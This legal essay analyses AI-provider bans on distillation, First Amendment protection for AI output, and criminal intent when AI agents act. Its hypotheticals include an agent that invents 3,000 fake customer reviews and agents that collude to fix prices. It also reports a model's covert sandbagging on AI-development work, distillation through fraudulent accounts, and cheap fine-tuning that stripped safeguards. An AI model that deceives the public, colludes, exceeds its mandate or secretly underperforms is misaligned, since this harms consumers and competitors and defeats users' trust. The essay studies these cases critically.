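### A non-compete for customers

The providers' clauses work like a non-compete placed on the customer, but without the limits on time and place that courts usually look for in an employee's non-compete. A customer may still compete freely if she does it without the provider's AI. That freedom will shrink if most programming comes to depend on AI agents and every good agent comes with the same clause.

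California law governs most of these contracts outside Europe, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. The state's ban on non-competes wouldn't help the seller, who isn't the provider's employee. A court would probably apply the reasonableness test from *Ixchel* instead, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The provider would argue that it only wants to stop customers from using the provider's investment to compete with it.

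The seller can earn a living without training a model, so her case is weaker than a sales manager's. But she has no more bargaining power than an hourly worker, so a rule protecting small customers would make sense.

### How distillation works

Providers worry most about distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. To copy a skill, such as fixing faulty code, a developer first collects thousands of prompts that call for it. The developer sends each prompt to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answer and any written reasoning it can get. It then throws out wrong or repetitive answers.

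The developer trains its own model, the student, on the pairs that remain. For each prompt, the training software adjusts the student's weights to raise the probability that the student gives to each successive token of the teacher's answer. After enough pairs, the student tends to answer new prompts much as the teacher would, without the developer ever needing to see the teacher's weights.

The teacher can also score several answers that the student writes to a question. The developer then trains the student towards the answers that scored well.

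Training a model on another model's outputs can be very cheap. In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions far better than the original Meta model. Companies also routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, so the dispute is only about distilling somebody else's.

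### Copyright and contract

Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of these terms would be hard to enforce, first because the providers probably own very little of what they are trying to control. American copyright protects the work of human authors, so most of what a model writes has no copyright, and the providers have mostly transferred any rights they do have in the output to their customers. Anthropic transfers its rights only to customers that comply with its terms, so it could say that a customer who built a rival never became the owner, but that helps only if there was a copyright to transfer. A developer that defends its own training as fair use would also be in an awkward position if it sued a customer for training on its output.

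The remaining option is contract, which binds only those who agree to it. If the seller posts her 40,000 answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has not breached the contract. Henderson and Lemley compare the providers to a dictionary publisher that tries to control how readers use the words they looked up.

Even a customer who did agree may have a defence, because federal copyright law can override state contract law under a doctrine called preemption. Courts disagree about how far it goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court enforced a licence that barred commercial use of telephone listings, which copyright didn't protect. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court refused to let a lyrics website use its terms to stop Google copying lyrics that the website didn't own. In 2024 Judge Alsup, in California, threw out the social network X's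 claims against a company that scraped public posts, partly because X was trying to create a private copyright system.

A provider can answer that it is asking a business to keep a promise about what it will build, which is a more ordinary claim, rather than claiming to own any text. This argument seems decent against a customer that knew about the clause but poor against one that merely clicked through. Antitrust law and copyright misuse doctrine might still defeat the clause if a court thought it mainly suppressed competition.

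Anthropic might also recover little if it won. Its terms limit each side's damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. On its face, the limit protects a customer in breach as well as Anthropic. A company that paid $50,000 in that period and built a rival worth millions would owe at most $50,000 in damages, unless a court refused to apply the limit to deliberate wrongdoing. Anthropic could still ask a court to order the company to stop. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since replaced, protected OpenAI better because it removed the limit for wilful misconduct.

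When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sued to enforce such terms, though some had suspended accounts. This doesn't prove that the terms are unenforceable, since companies have many reasons not to sue, but a provider that expected to win easily would have had plenty of people to sue.

### Reverse engineering

Trade secret law lets someone who fairly obtains a product take it apart, work out how it was made, and use what they learn, even though providers would rather it didn't. A furniture maker, for example, can buy a rival's chair and saw through a joint to see how it was built. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lists theft, bribery and misrepresentation as improper means of getting a secret, and expressly excludes reverse engineering from that category. Reverse engineering spreads know-how and puts downward pressure on prices. An inventor who wants stronger protection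 can apply for a patent, which requires publishing the invention.

Distillation looks much like reverse engineering, since the rival developer studies a product by using it. The provider also has trouble identifying the trade secret, because it gives each answer to a customer who has no duty to keep it confidential. The provider would have to argue that the secret is the model's abilities as a whole, and that a rival can take them by asking enough questions.

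The main reply is that a developer should lose the freedom if it knowingly breaches terms it accepted. A developer that accepts a ban on extraction while planning to ignore it has not obtained the product fairly, and if it also gives a false name, it has used misrepresentation. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) lends this some support. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

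However, if a standard form could remove the freedom to reverse engineer, every manufacturer would print one on the box. A California Supreme Court justice raised a similar objection in a 2003 case about DVD encryption, doubting that a consumer form contract could make reverse engineering an improper means. The law should probably distinguish between breaking the terms and lying to gain access. The seller who openly saves her answers may owe damages for breach of contract, but she hasn't stolen a secret. A developer that poses as invented customers has a much weaker claim to the freedom.

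Anti-hacking law adds little to these contracts, because breaking terms of use doesn't by itself violate it. But a developer that returns under new names after a provider has banned it starts to resemble the defendant in Facebook v. Power Ventures, which was held liable for continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. It alleged that they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms and its ban on access from China. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000, or roughly 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

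The campaigns allegedly focused on coding and agents' use of tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and write out the reasoning behind finished responses, both of which produce useful training data. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations.

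None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly alleged to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest output.

The 24-hour switch is hard to explain as ordinary use, and the false accounts make this conduct much more serious than a customer quietly breaching a contract. Anthropic also attributes the Chinese developers' rapid progress "in significant part" to extraction from American models. Its published figures don't establish that, because they measure traffic, not how much any rival model improved.

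A lawsuit on these facts would also have to address the resellers through which the developers allegedly reached Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The reseller accepted Anthropic's terms, but the developer using it may have accepted only the reseller's. Anthropic would need to show that the developer controlled the accounts or induced the reseller to break its promise, and would then need a court order that had some effect in China.

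### When the agent accepts the terms

Suppose the furniture seller tells her agent to get her a cheap chatbot for wood-care questions, and goes to bed. The agent opens an account with a second AI company and ticks the box accepting its terms. It then collects 50,000 answers and trains a small model on them. In the morning she starts selling the model to other workshops.

If an agent breaks a contract, its user is probably the one in breach. The 1999 Act lets an electronic agent make a contract that its user never reads, and liability for breach doesn't normally depend on fault. Google's terms also make developers "solely responsible" for what agentic services do, and forbid them to automatically bypass requests for human confirmation.

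Her best argument is that the agent had no authority to accept the terms for her. Anthropic and OpenAI both require anyone who accepts their terms for someone else to have that authority. A court would probably find that a request to get a chatbot covers opening an ordinary account, but it might hesitate to find that the request also covers a promise restricting what she may build and sell. However, if there was no contract, the agent had no permission to use the service, so this argument could leave her little better off.

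The case is more awkward if the agent gets the 50,000 answers from its own underlying model, because the provider's product has chosen and carried out a method that the provider's terms forbid. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that failing to enforce a term doesn't waive it. But it would be harsh to hold the seller responsible when the provider could have trained the agent to warn her.

The agent made no promise and has no legal duty to refuse. A human employee would not usually be liable for the employer's breach of contract, and businesses sometimes decide that it is cheaper to break a contract and pay damages. The agent should tell the seller about the clause and let her choose. It should not open accounts in false names, because she isn't free to do that herself and so can't delegate it to the agent.

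### Open refusals and hidden ones

A provider can also build the restriction into the model instead of relying on its contract. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model gave deliberately weaker help when it detected work on frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure to train large models. Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology visibly switched users to another model, but the restriction on AI development gave users no sign that it was active. Anthropic disclosed it only in a paragraph of a 319-page document.

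Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but nobody could tell whether their own traffic was affected. A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, argued that researchers would never know whether the model was performing as well as it could. Other critics complained that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals altogether.

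A hidden refusal wastes an honest user's time and may spoil her work, when an open one would let her go elsewhere. Secrecy's one advantage is that someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it works. But a human agent who secretly did a poor job because the client might later compete with his employer would breach the duty of loyalty, just like the shopping agent that bought the $450 item. Providers that want people to trust agents with important work shouldn't build them to do this.

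### What enforceable bans would reward

One argument for enforcing the bans is that investors have less reason to fund a model, including its safety testing, if a rival can copy its skills for a small fraction of the development cost. Anthropic also says that copies are unlikely to keep its safeguards. This is plausible, because if a model is trained only on Claude's answers about code, its training data will include few examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon.

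But the original safeguards are also fragile. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which fine-tuning that cost less than a dollar removed ChatGPT's safeguards. A rival that distils a model can also add its own safeguards, but the clauses forbid distillation whether or not it does. This suggests that the clauses are mostly about competition.

The bans also discourage research that would make AI safer. A university team has to train a student model on a teacher model's answers to find out whether it picks up the teacher's faults. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five providers' terms and found that vague wording left researchers unsure what they were allowed to do. Cautious researchers will drop a project when in doubt, but someone running 20,000 false accounts will carry on. Stricter enforcement could therefore fall mainly on the people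 who already try to comply.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave that to each company's terms. That seems right, although they admit that developers would have fewer tools against misuse until legislators act. A statute could penalise extraction through false accounts and the release of copies without safeguards, while protecting good-faith research and small specialised models like the seller's.

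A provider's duty to tell customers when it has deliberately limited their results should also cover technical defences. Anthropic is developing measures to make Claude's output less useful for distillation without making it worse for legitimate customers. If such a measure mistook the seller's 40,000 questions about wood care for an attack, she might get worse answers for months and blame the model. Having to tell her would give the provider a reason to make fewer such mistakes and give her a chance to complain.

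## Free expression when an AI agent speaks

The furniture seller's agent also advertises for her. Suppose she approves a post on Friday comparing one of her chairs with a rival's, tells the agent to write more like it, and goes away for the weekend. By Monday the agent has published 10,000 more comparisons, 3,000 of them under the names of customers it invented. If the government tries to punish her or regulate the company behind the agent, someone will probably invoke the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids it to abridge the freedom of speech.

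### How a free speech claim works

The First Amendment restrains only the government, so the marketplace can delete all 10,001 posts, and the agent's developer can train it to refuse to write them. But a court's award of damages counts as government action, so people can use the First Amendment as a defence when a private party sues them over their words.

A judge has to decide whether the case involves speech and, if so, whether it is one of the few unprotected kinds, such as fraud, threats and incitement to imminent violence. For the speech to be protected, someone with constitutional rights must also have an interest in it, usually because they said it, but sometimes because they want to hear it.

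The judge then checks whether the law singles out a subject or an opinion. If so, the judge normally applies strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and the least restrictive means of serving it, as Branum explains in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?* (2026). If the law burdens speech for some other reason, as a limit on loudspeakers does, the judge usually applies intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny, so the choice of test often decides the case.

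Advertising gets less protection than other speech. Courts apply roughly intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on truthful advertisements, and misleading advertisements get no protection. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can also make advertisers disclose plain facts if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception.

### Justice Barrett's question

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could remove or rank posts. The majority indicated that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed, but sent the cases back for more fact-finding. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how far this reasoning would apply if software made the decisions.

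Barrett thought the First Amendment protects people's choice to remove posts promoting a certain candidate, even if they write an algorithm to find the posts and software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool", ask it to remove "hateful" content, and leave a language model to determine what is hateful. She left that question open.

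The furniture seller makes the kind of choice Barrett considers protected when she tells her agent never to mention a rival's prices. She chooses much less when she says "Write more like it." People often delegate this vaguely. A newspaper owner, for example, may tell an editor to keep hateful letters out of the paper without reading them. But the editor is a person with free speech rights of his own, so nobody needs to trace his every decision back to the owner.

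In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose ruled that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the ruling. The ruling fits Barrett's doubts about algorithms that only follow users' tastes. But an editor's job is as much to choose what goes on the front page as to choose what to leave out.

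### The developer as speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, compare an AI company to a publisher who sets up a newspaper to produce the most reliable reporting. The company chooses what to train on and uses human feedback to encourage some answers and discourage others. It uses algorithms instead of hiring reporters, but in their view that shouldn't change the analysis. They concede that the argument may prove too much, because companies do many things that affect what they say, and the First Amendment can't protect all of them.

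Salib (2024) argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that people communicate through software only when they have a message and work to make the software convey it. The designer of a video game about a totalitarian state does this, even if the game generates some scenes at random. The developer of a language model instead wants a system that can say nearly anything. GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably had no message. Training a model to have good values doesn't make its words the developer's either, just as a mother who teaches her child to be kind isn't speaking through him when he says he loves an aunt she can't stand.

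Salib's argument is more persuasive for most output, including the 10,000 chair comparisons, because the developer has never heard of the seller's chairs. But it is weaker when the developer has deliberately trained the model to treat a subject in a certain way, for example by declining to endorse political candidates. Salib distinguishes the output from the act of shaping it, and accepts that shaping it might sometimes be expressive. A law requiring every model to praise the governor would override the developer's choice about what to publish, even if the developer couldn't foresee any of the sentences the model would write.

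Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a similar middle position at a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026). She said that neither extreme is right and that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive.

### The user as speaker

The seller can easily claim free-speech protection for the post she approved, because she read it and published it as her own. It doesn't matter that software drafted it. Even Salib agrees that people who adopt an AI system's words make those words their own speech.

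Salib doesn't think the words are the user's before that. If Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and Betty writes one that wrongly puts cream in the sauce, both the haiku and the mistake are Betty's. Salib thinks someone who prompts a model is in Amber's position. She wants something she hasn't thought of and may reject what she gets. More detailed prompts narrow the range of answers but don't make them her message.

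Volokh and his co-authors answer that people also have a right to the tools they speak with. Several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects filming police officers in public because the person filming can show the video to others, even though the camera itself is not a speaker. Generative AI is likewise a tool for making speech. This argument works well when the user looks at the draft before publishing it. Salib also thinks the First Amendment applies to such tools, but less strictly than to speech.

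When an agent publishes by itself, the user doesn't adopt the words first, as they normally would. For such cases, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* proposes a test borrowed from the US Copyright Office, based on how much a human contributed creatively and how predictably the output followed from that contribution. A journalist who has AI tighten her article passes. An artist who picks from hundreds of generated images and arranges them gets protection for the selection and arrangement. A campaign worker who sets a swarm of agents to write, post and refine thousands of messages fails, because he contributed nothing to any particular message.

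By that test, the seller's 10,000 posts would probably fail too. But the test seems too strict about predictability. If the agent wrote 10,000 accurate posts saying that her chairs are solid oak, she couldn't have predicted the sentences, but they would carry exactly the message she wanted. Similarly, a candidate who gives volunteers talking points doesn't know what they will say on each doorstep. The volunteers again have their own rights, but the candidate surely has an interest in the campaign as well.

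Mwafulirwa (2026) argues in *A Free Speech Dilemma* that courts should examine the evidence for a human link, including how much of the training data humans wrote and how far prompts shape the output. It is sensible to consider prompts, but the training data test would give two identical posts different protection if one model was trained on more human writing than the other, which neither the principal nor her readers could check.

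### The listener

Volokh and his co-authors think the best argument for protecting AI output rests on the rights of the people who receive it. Readers can still learn from Aristotle, although the dead have no constitutional rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, so it didn't matter whether a foreign government had any. On this view, AI output can be protected even if no person chose or foresaw the words, provided that someone wants to read them.

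Salib accepts that listeners have rights but thinks those rights are weak when the speaker has none. He relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American professors wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had refused a visa. The Court held that he had no First Amendment right to enter and speak, and that the professors' wish to hear him could not overcome the government's "legitimate and bona fide" reason for refusing. The law professor Cass Sunstein attributes the decision to the government's special power over immigration. Salib responds that *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945) was also an immigration case, but a union organiser already living in the United States received much stronger protection. He argues that this was because the organiser had speech rights of his own.

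*Bridges* shows that a speaker's rights add something. But both cases were about whether a person could be in the country, while AI output reaches people as text, much like the mail in *Lamont*. Volokh and his co-authors therefore have the stronger precedent when a state tries to stop a willing adult from reading what a model writes about abortion or climate change.

The Knight Institute essay objects that the speakers in the earlier cases on listeners' rights were human. It cites a court ruling that found no right to listen to captive monkeys, and *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected a broad claim by people who said censorship of others had deprived them of things to read. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly observes that a tree doesn't become a speaker because someone hears it fall.

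The comparison to a tree is poor because AI models, unlike trees, are built to answer questions in English. The point from *Murthy* is better, but it mostly defeats vague claims. If a state orders a model to refuse questions about abortion law, a woman who asks one has a specific claim because she was denied an answer to her question.

Listeners' rights help the seller less. Few people asked for her 10,000 posts, and nobody has an interest in a fake customer's opinion.

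Other legal systems explicitly protect the listener's interest. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information", and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar provision. Evelyn Mary Aswad applies international law to AI output in an article introduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026). Both treaties also let governments restrict speech when necessary for reasons the treaties list, so a listener who can more easily show that the right applies may still lose.

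### The agent itself

In 2016 Toni Massaro and Helen Norton argued that little in American doctrine would rule out free speech rights for sufficiently advanced AI. Such AI could contribute ideas and information, which is much of what the First Amendment is for. Salib replies that Belgians can contribute these too, yet they have no First Amendment rights while they are in Belgium. An appeals court also held in 1983 that a talking cat was not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights.

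Current law is clearly against giving an AI agent free speech rights of its own. Such rights would also cause a problem that no earlier extension of rights has caused, because an agent can copy itself at almost no cost and American law doesn't let the government limit some speakers' output to give others an equal voice.

### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot character. His mother sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's output.

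On 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men barred by law from buying its beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared the chatbot to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model are speech. Conway thought the output looked more like that of the AI tool Barrett had described than like a human choice carried out by an algorithm. She let most of the mother's claims proceed.

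*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes Conway's remark about words strung together and responds, "Say what?" TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also calls it wacky to question whether such words are speech, however tragic the case. Conway's comparison with Barrett's AI tool seems incomplete, because Barrett was asking whether a company had expressed itself, which is the wrong question if the claim belongs to the users.

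The case ended before anyone could resolve this. The judge dismissed it after the parties settled in January 2026, as Mealey's' *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) reports. In *Garcia*, one trial judge only declined, early in the case, to decide whether AI output is speech, though people sometimes cite the case as holding that it isn't.

Plaintiffs and companies are now fighting in court over whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to copy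 that suit. As of early December 2026, no federal appeals court appears to have decided the question.

AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that full First Amendment protection for chatbot output would defeat most negligence claims unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement. Branum is less worried, since the First Amendment doesn't excuse defective design merely because a product communicates. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot's tendency to agree with a despairing teenager is a design defect or a message. The worst cases tend to involve behavior like this.

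### The seller's 10,001 posts

Most of the seller's legal trouble doesn't depend on whether AI output is speech, because her posts are advertisements, and false advertisements have no free-speech protection, whoever writes them.

| Who might claim protection | The post she approved | Accurate posts she never read | Posts by invented customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | Yes, as advertising | Arguable | No |
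| The developer | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| Readers | Yes | Yes, probably the best claim | No |
| The agent | No | No | No |

The accurate posts have a better chance of protection than the scholarly argument about authorship suggests. Courts began protecting advertising largely because consumers benefit from information about products. A shopper who learns that one chair is oak and the other is veneer benefits equally whether the seller or the seller's software wrote the comparison. A state could still restrict the flood of posts as a nuisance, since a limit on volume needn't depend on their content.

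If the agent wrote that a rival's chairs collapse, and they don't, the rival could sue the seller under the Lanham Act, the main federal law on false advertising between businesses. The rival wouldn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive anyone. Defamation is a separate claim with its own rules about fault. The FTC also expects advertisers to have evidence for factual claims before they make them, which the seller can hardly have for posts she hasn't read.

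Inventing customers breaks a more specific rule. Since October 2024 the FTC has prohibited businesses from creating or selling reviews and testimonials by people who don't exist, including AI-generated ones. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, so 3,000 fake testimonials could in theory cost her more than $150 million. But to get those penalties, the FTC has to show that she knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the conduct was deceptive and prohibited. If she had no idea what her agent was doing, the FTC might make her stop without imposing a penalty.

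California's bot law has a similar weakness. Since 2019 it has forbidden people to use a bot online to sell something or influence a vote if they intend to mislead others about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about what it says. Clearly disclosing the bot avoids liability. Legislators meant to stop deceptions like the fake customers. But if the agent invented the customers without being asked, the seller didn't intend to mislead anyone, and the agent isn't a person who can break the law.

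### Making bots and developers disclose things

Newer laws on chatbots rely less on intent. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. New York requires similar reminders during long conversations. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

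These disclosure duties should be fairly safe under the First Amendment when they apply to a company that runs a known chatbot. They add a fact without suppressing anything, and Volokh and his co-authors note that giving listeners more information fits a theory based on their interests. However, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in *Moody* that the Court should reconsider *Zauderer*, the decision that makes factual disclosure rules easy to defend.

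Political bots are a harder case. The Supreme Court confirmed Americans' long-standing right to hand out anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Branum imagines a campaign volunteer who tells an agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later the agent is still writing and posting its own appeals. In this example, the state requires a label on machine-made election messages but exempts identical messages that a person wrote or adopted, so somebody has to decide which posts the volunteer adopted.

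Branum argues that no tool can do this reliably. Software that detects AI writing makes too many mistakes, and it flags non-native English speakers unfairly often. A record of how a file was made may show that AI was used without showing that a person endorsed the words. Platforms would be tempted to check instead that each account belongs to a real person, which would take away people's anonymity and still wouldn't show who wrote anything. This is the best practical argument against making protection depend on human authorship. It is weaker in the furniture seller's case, because a court dealing with one advertiser can demand her prompts and logs.

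Outright bans on political content do badly in court. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material but left in place its requirement that audio recordings carry a spoken disclosure.

Governments also want developers to disclose how they build their models. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data that addresses twelve listed topics, as Nathan and colleagues note. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law compelled it to speak and to give away trade secrets, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

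On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he thought xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

The law requires xAI itself to publish a summary of its training data, so this case doesn't depend on who speaks when a model writes. It depends on which legal test applies to the summary. If the summary counts as factual information for customers, California should win easily. If a judge treats it as ordinary compelled speech, many other disclosure rules for AI companies will be in doubt. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face but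 thinks the suit is worth following for its constitutional arguments.

### What broad or weak protection would reward

Salib worries mainly about safety. He expects that laws against catastrophic misuse will have to limit what models can output, for instance by forbidding developers to release a model until they stop it from producing formulas for new chemical weapons. Preventing mass murder is a compelling interest, so a narrow law of this kind might survive strict scrutiny. But Salib thinks that the best safety rules apply early and broadly, and that lawmakers who fear losing in court will write weaker ones. Developers would then have less reason to spend money on safeguards that their competitors can skip.

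Broad protection would also help companies resist laws about ordinary harms. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which alter photographs to remove people's clothes. On Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* page, Mike Masnick says he thinks the tools deserve contempt but the law is far too broad. Judges can strike down a badly drafted law without deciding that everything a model produces is an opinion.

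Much of what an agent writes consists of commands to computers to place orders, move money or delete files. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law aimed at what the code did. Courts could treat agents' commands the same way, which would leave legislators plenty of room to regulate the most dangerous things agents do.

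Weak protection is also dangerous, which people who care about safety sometimes underrate. The free speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in *Garcia*, that governments would gain "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise prefers protection to letting the government decide what AI may say. If one state's officials dislike what a model says about gender identity and threaten its developer with lawsuits, the developer may find it cheapest to train a single evasive model for all fifty states. The officials would then in effect be another hidden principal, and users elsewhere would get worse answers without knowing why.

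Governments can pressure developers without passing a law. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A government is entitled to choose what it buys, but a developer that wants the contract might change the model everyone else uses. Techdirt's *1st amendment* page describes a bill that Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz introduced in June 2026 against officials who coerce companies into suppressing speech. The bill would help, but officials could still persuade companies, which is easy when those companies have government contracts.

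The two dangers are serious, but they mostly come from different laws. A law that dictates what models say about abortion should face strict scrutiny even if no human chose the words, because readers lose access to arguments they might have wanted to read. A requirement to test whether a model helps people make nerve agents doesn't favor any viewpoint. Branum's approach of asking whose rights each law burdens can distinguish these cases, while a rule that AI output is never speech treats them alike. Branum's approach will help less with laws against "manipulation" or "misinformation", where officials can present a disagreement over opinions as a matter of safety.

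For the seller, the choice of rule would mainly affect how her provider designs the approval step. If protection depends on her having adopted each post, the provider has a reason to show her drafts before they go out and to record what she approved. That incentive is good for one post or twenty, but for 10,000 the provider would probably add an "approve all" button, and a court would have to decide whether pressing it made the posts her speech.

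## Criminal intent when the AI agent does the act

The FTC can fine the furniture seller for the customers her agent invented if she should have known about them. To send her to prison, a prosecutor would usually have to prove what she actually knew or wanted. Suppose she tells the agent only to raise profit, and it agrees with the agents of four rival sellers that nobody will list an oak dining table below $900. Fixing prices with competitors is a felony in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. But possibly none of the five sellers knew about the agreement.

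### Acts and states of mind

Most crimes require both a prohibited act (actus reus) and a guilty mind (mens rea). Walking out of a restaurant in a stranger's coat is theft only if you know the coat isn't yours.

American lawyers usually distinguish four levels of mens rea, following the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. An arsonist who burns down a furniture workshop to kill its owner acts with purpose, because he wants her dead. An owner who burns it down for the insurance money, aware that the night watchman is asleep upstairs, kills him with knowledge, because she is practically certain that he will die, even though she doesn't want him to. Someone who has read that rags soaked in linseed oil can catch fire by themselves, but still leaves a heap of them by the stairs, acts with recklessness, which means consciously disregarding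 a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Someone who leaves the rags there without ever thinking of the risk acts with negligence if any reasonable person in the trade would have thought of it.

According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, most ordinary federal crimes require the defendant to have known the facts of what he was doing. Believing that it was legal is not usually a defence. Negligence is rarely enough for a serious crime, and relatively few offences require no guilty mind at all.

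The intent requirement protects people from punishment for accidents and honest mistakes. Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer, collected spent bomb casings from an air force range in Michigan and made $84 from them. He thought the air force had abandoned them. In 1952 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had never had to decide whether he meant to take someone else's property. Prison and a criminal record are severe enough that most people would reserve them for those who chose to do wrong. People would also find it hard to run a business or drive to work if any accident could send them to prison.

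These reasons apply fully to the furniture seller, since she is the one who would go to prison, but not to her agent. However, the requirement has always had an unwritten practical safeguard. Complicated crimes take planning, and before AI agents could do that planning, some human had thought of every cartel or fraud the police found.

### Using someone else's hands

If a person uses someone unwitting to commit a crime, the law calls the unwitting person an innocent agent and punishes the person who used them. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, gives the example of an old English case in which Saunders handed his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. An American federal statute has much the same effect, punishing anyone who wilfully causes an act that would have been a crime if he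 had done it himself.

An AI agent fits the wife's role well. If the seller orders her agent to fix prices, she can't avoid liability by pointing out that software sent the messages. Courts regard the agent as a tool, but that doesn't help her, because people can commit crimes with tools. Saunders, however, meant to kill somebody, and a seller who asked only for more profit had no comparable intention, so innocent agency doesn't apply to her.

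Aiding and abetting covers people who do something to further somebody else's crime and want it to succeed. This matters mainly for AI companies, because some of their customers are bound to be criminals. Just Security compares two cases. Managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution advertisements to keep them from attracting the police, and coached advertisers on their wording. Two managers pleaded guilty and three others were convicted at trial, on charges that required a similar intent. FedEx allegedly went on shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial.

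An AI company that sells the same agent to everybody looks much more like FedEx. If no customer meant any harm, the company hasn't aided a crime, because an AI agent can't commit one.

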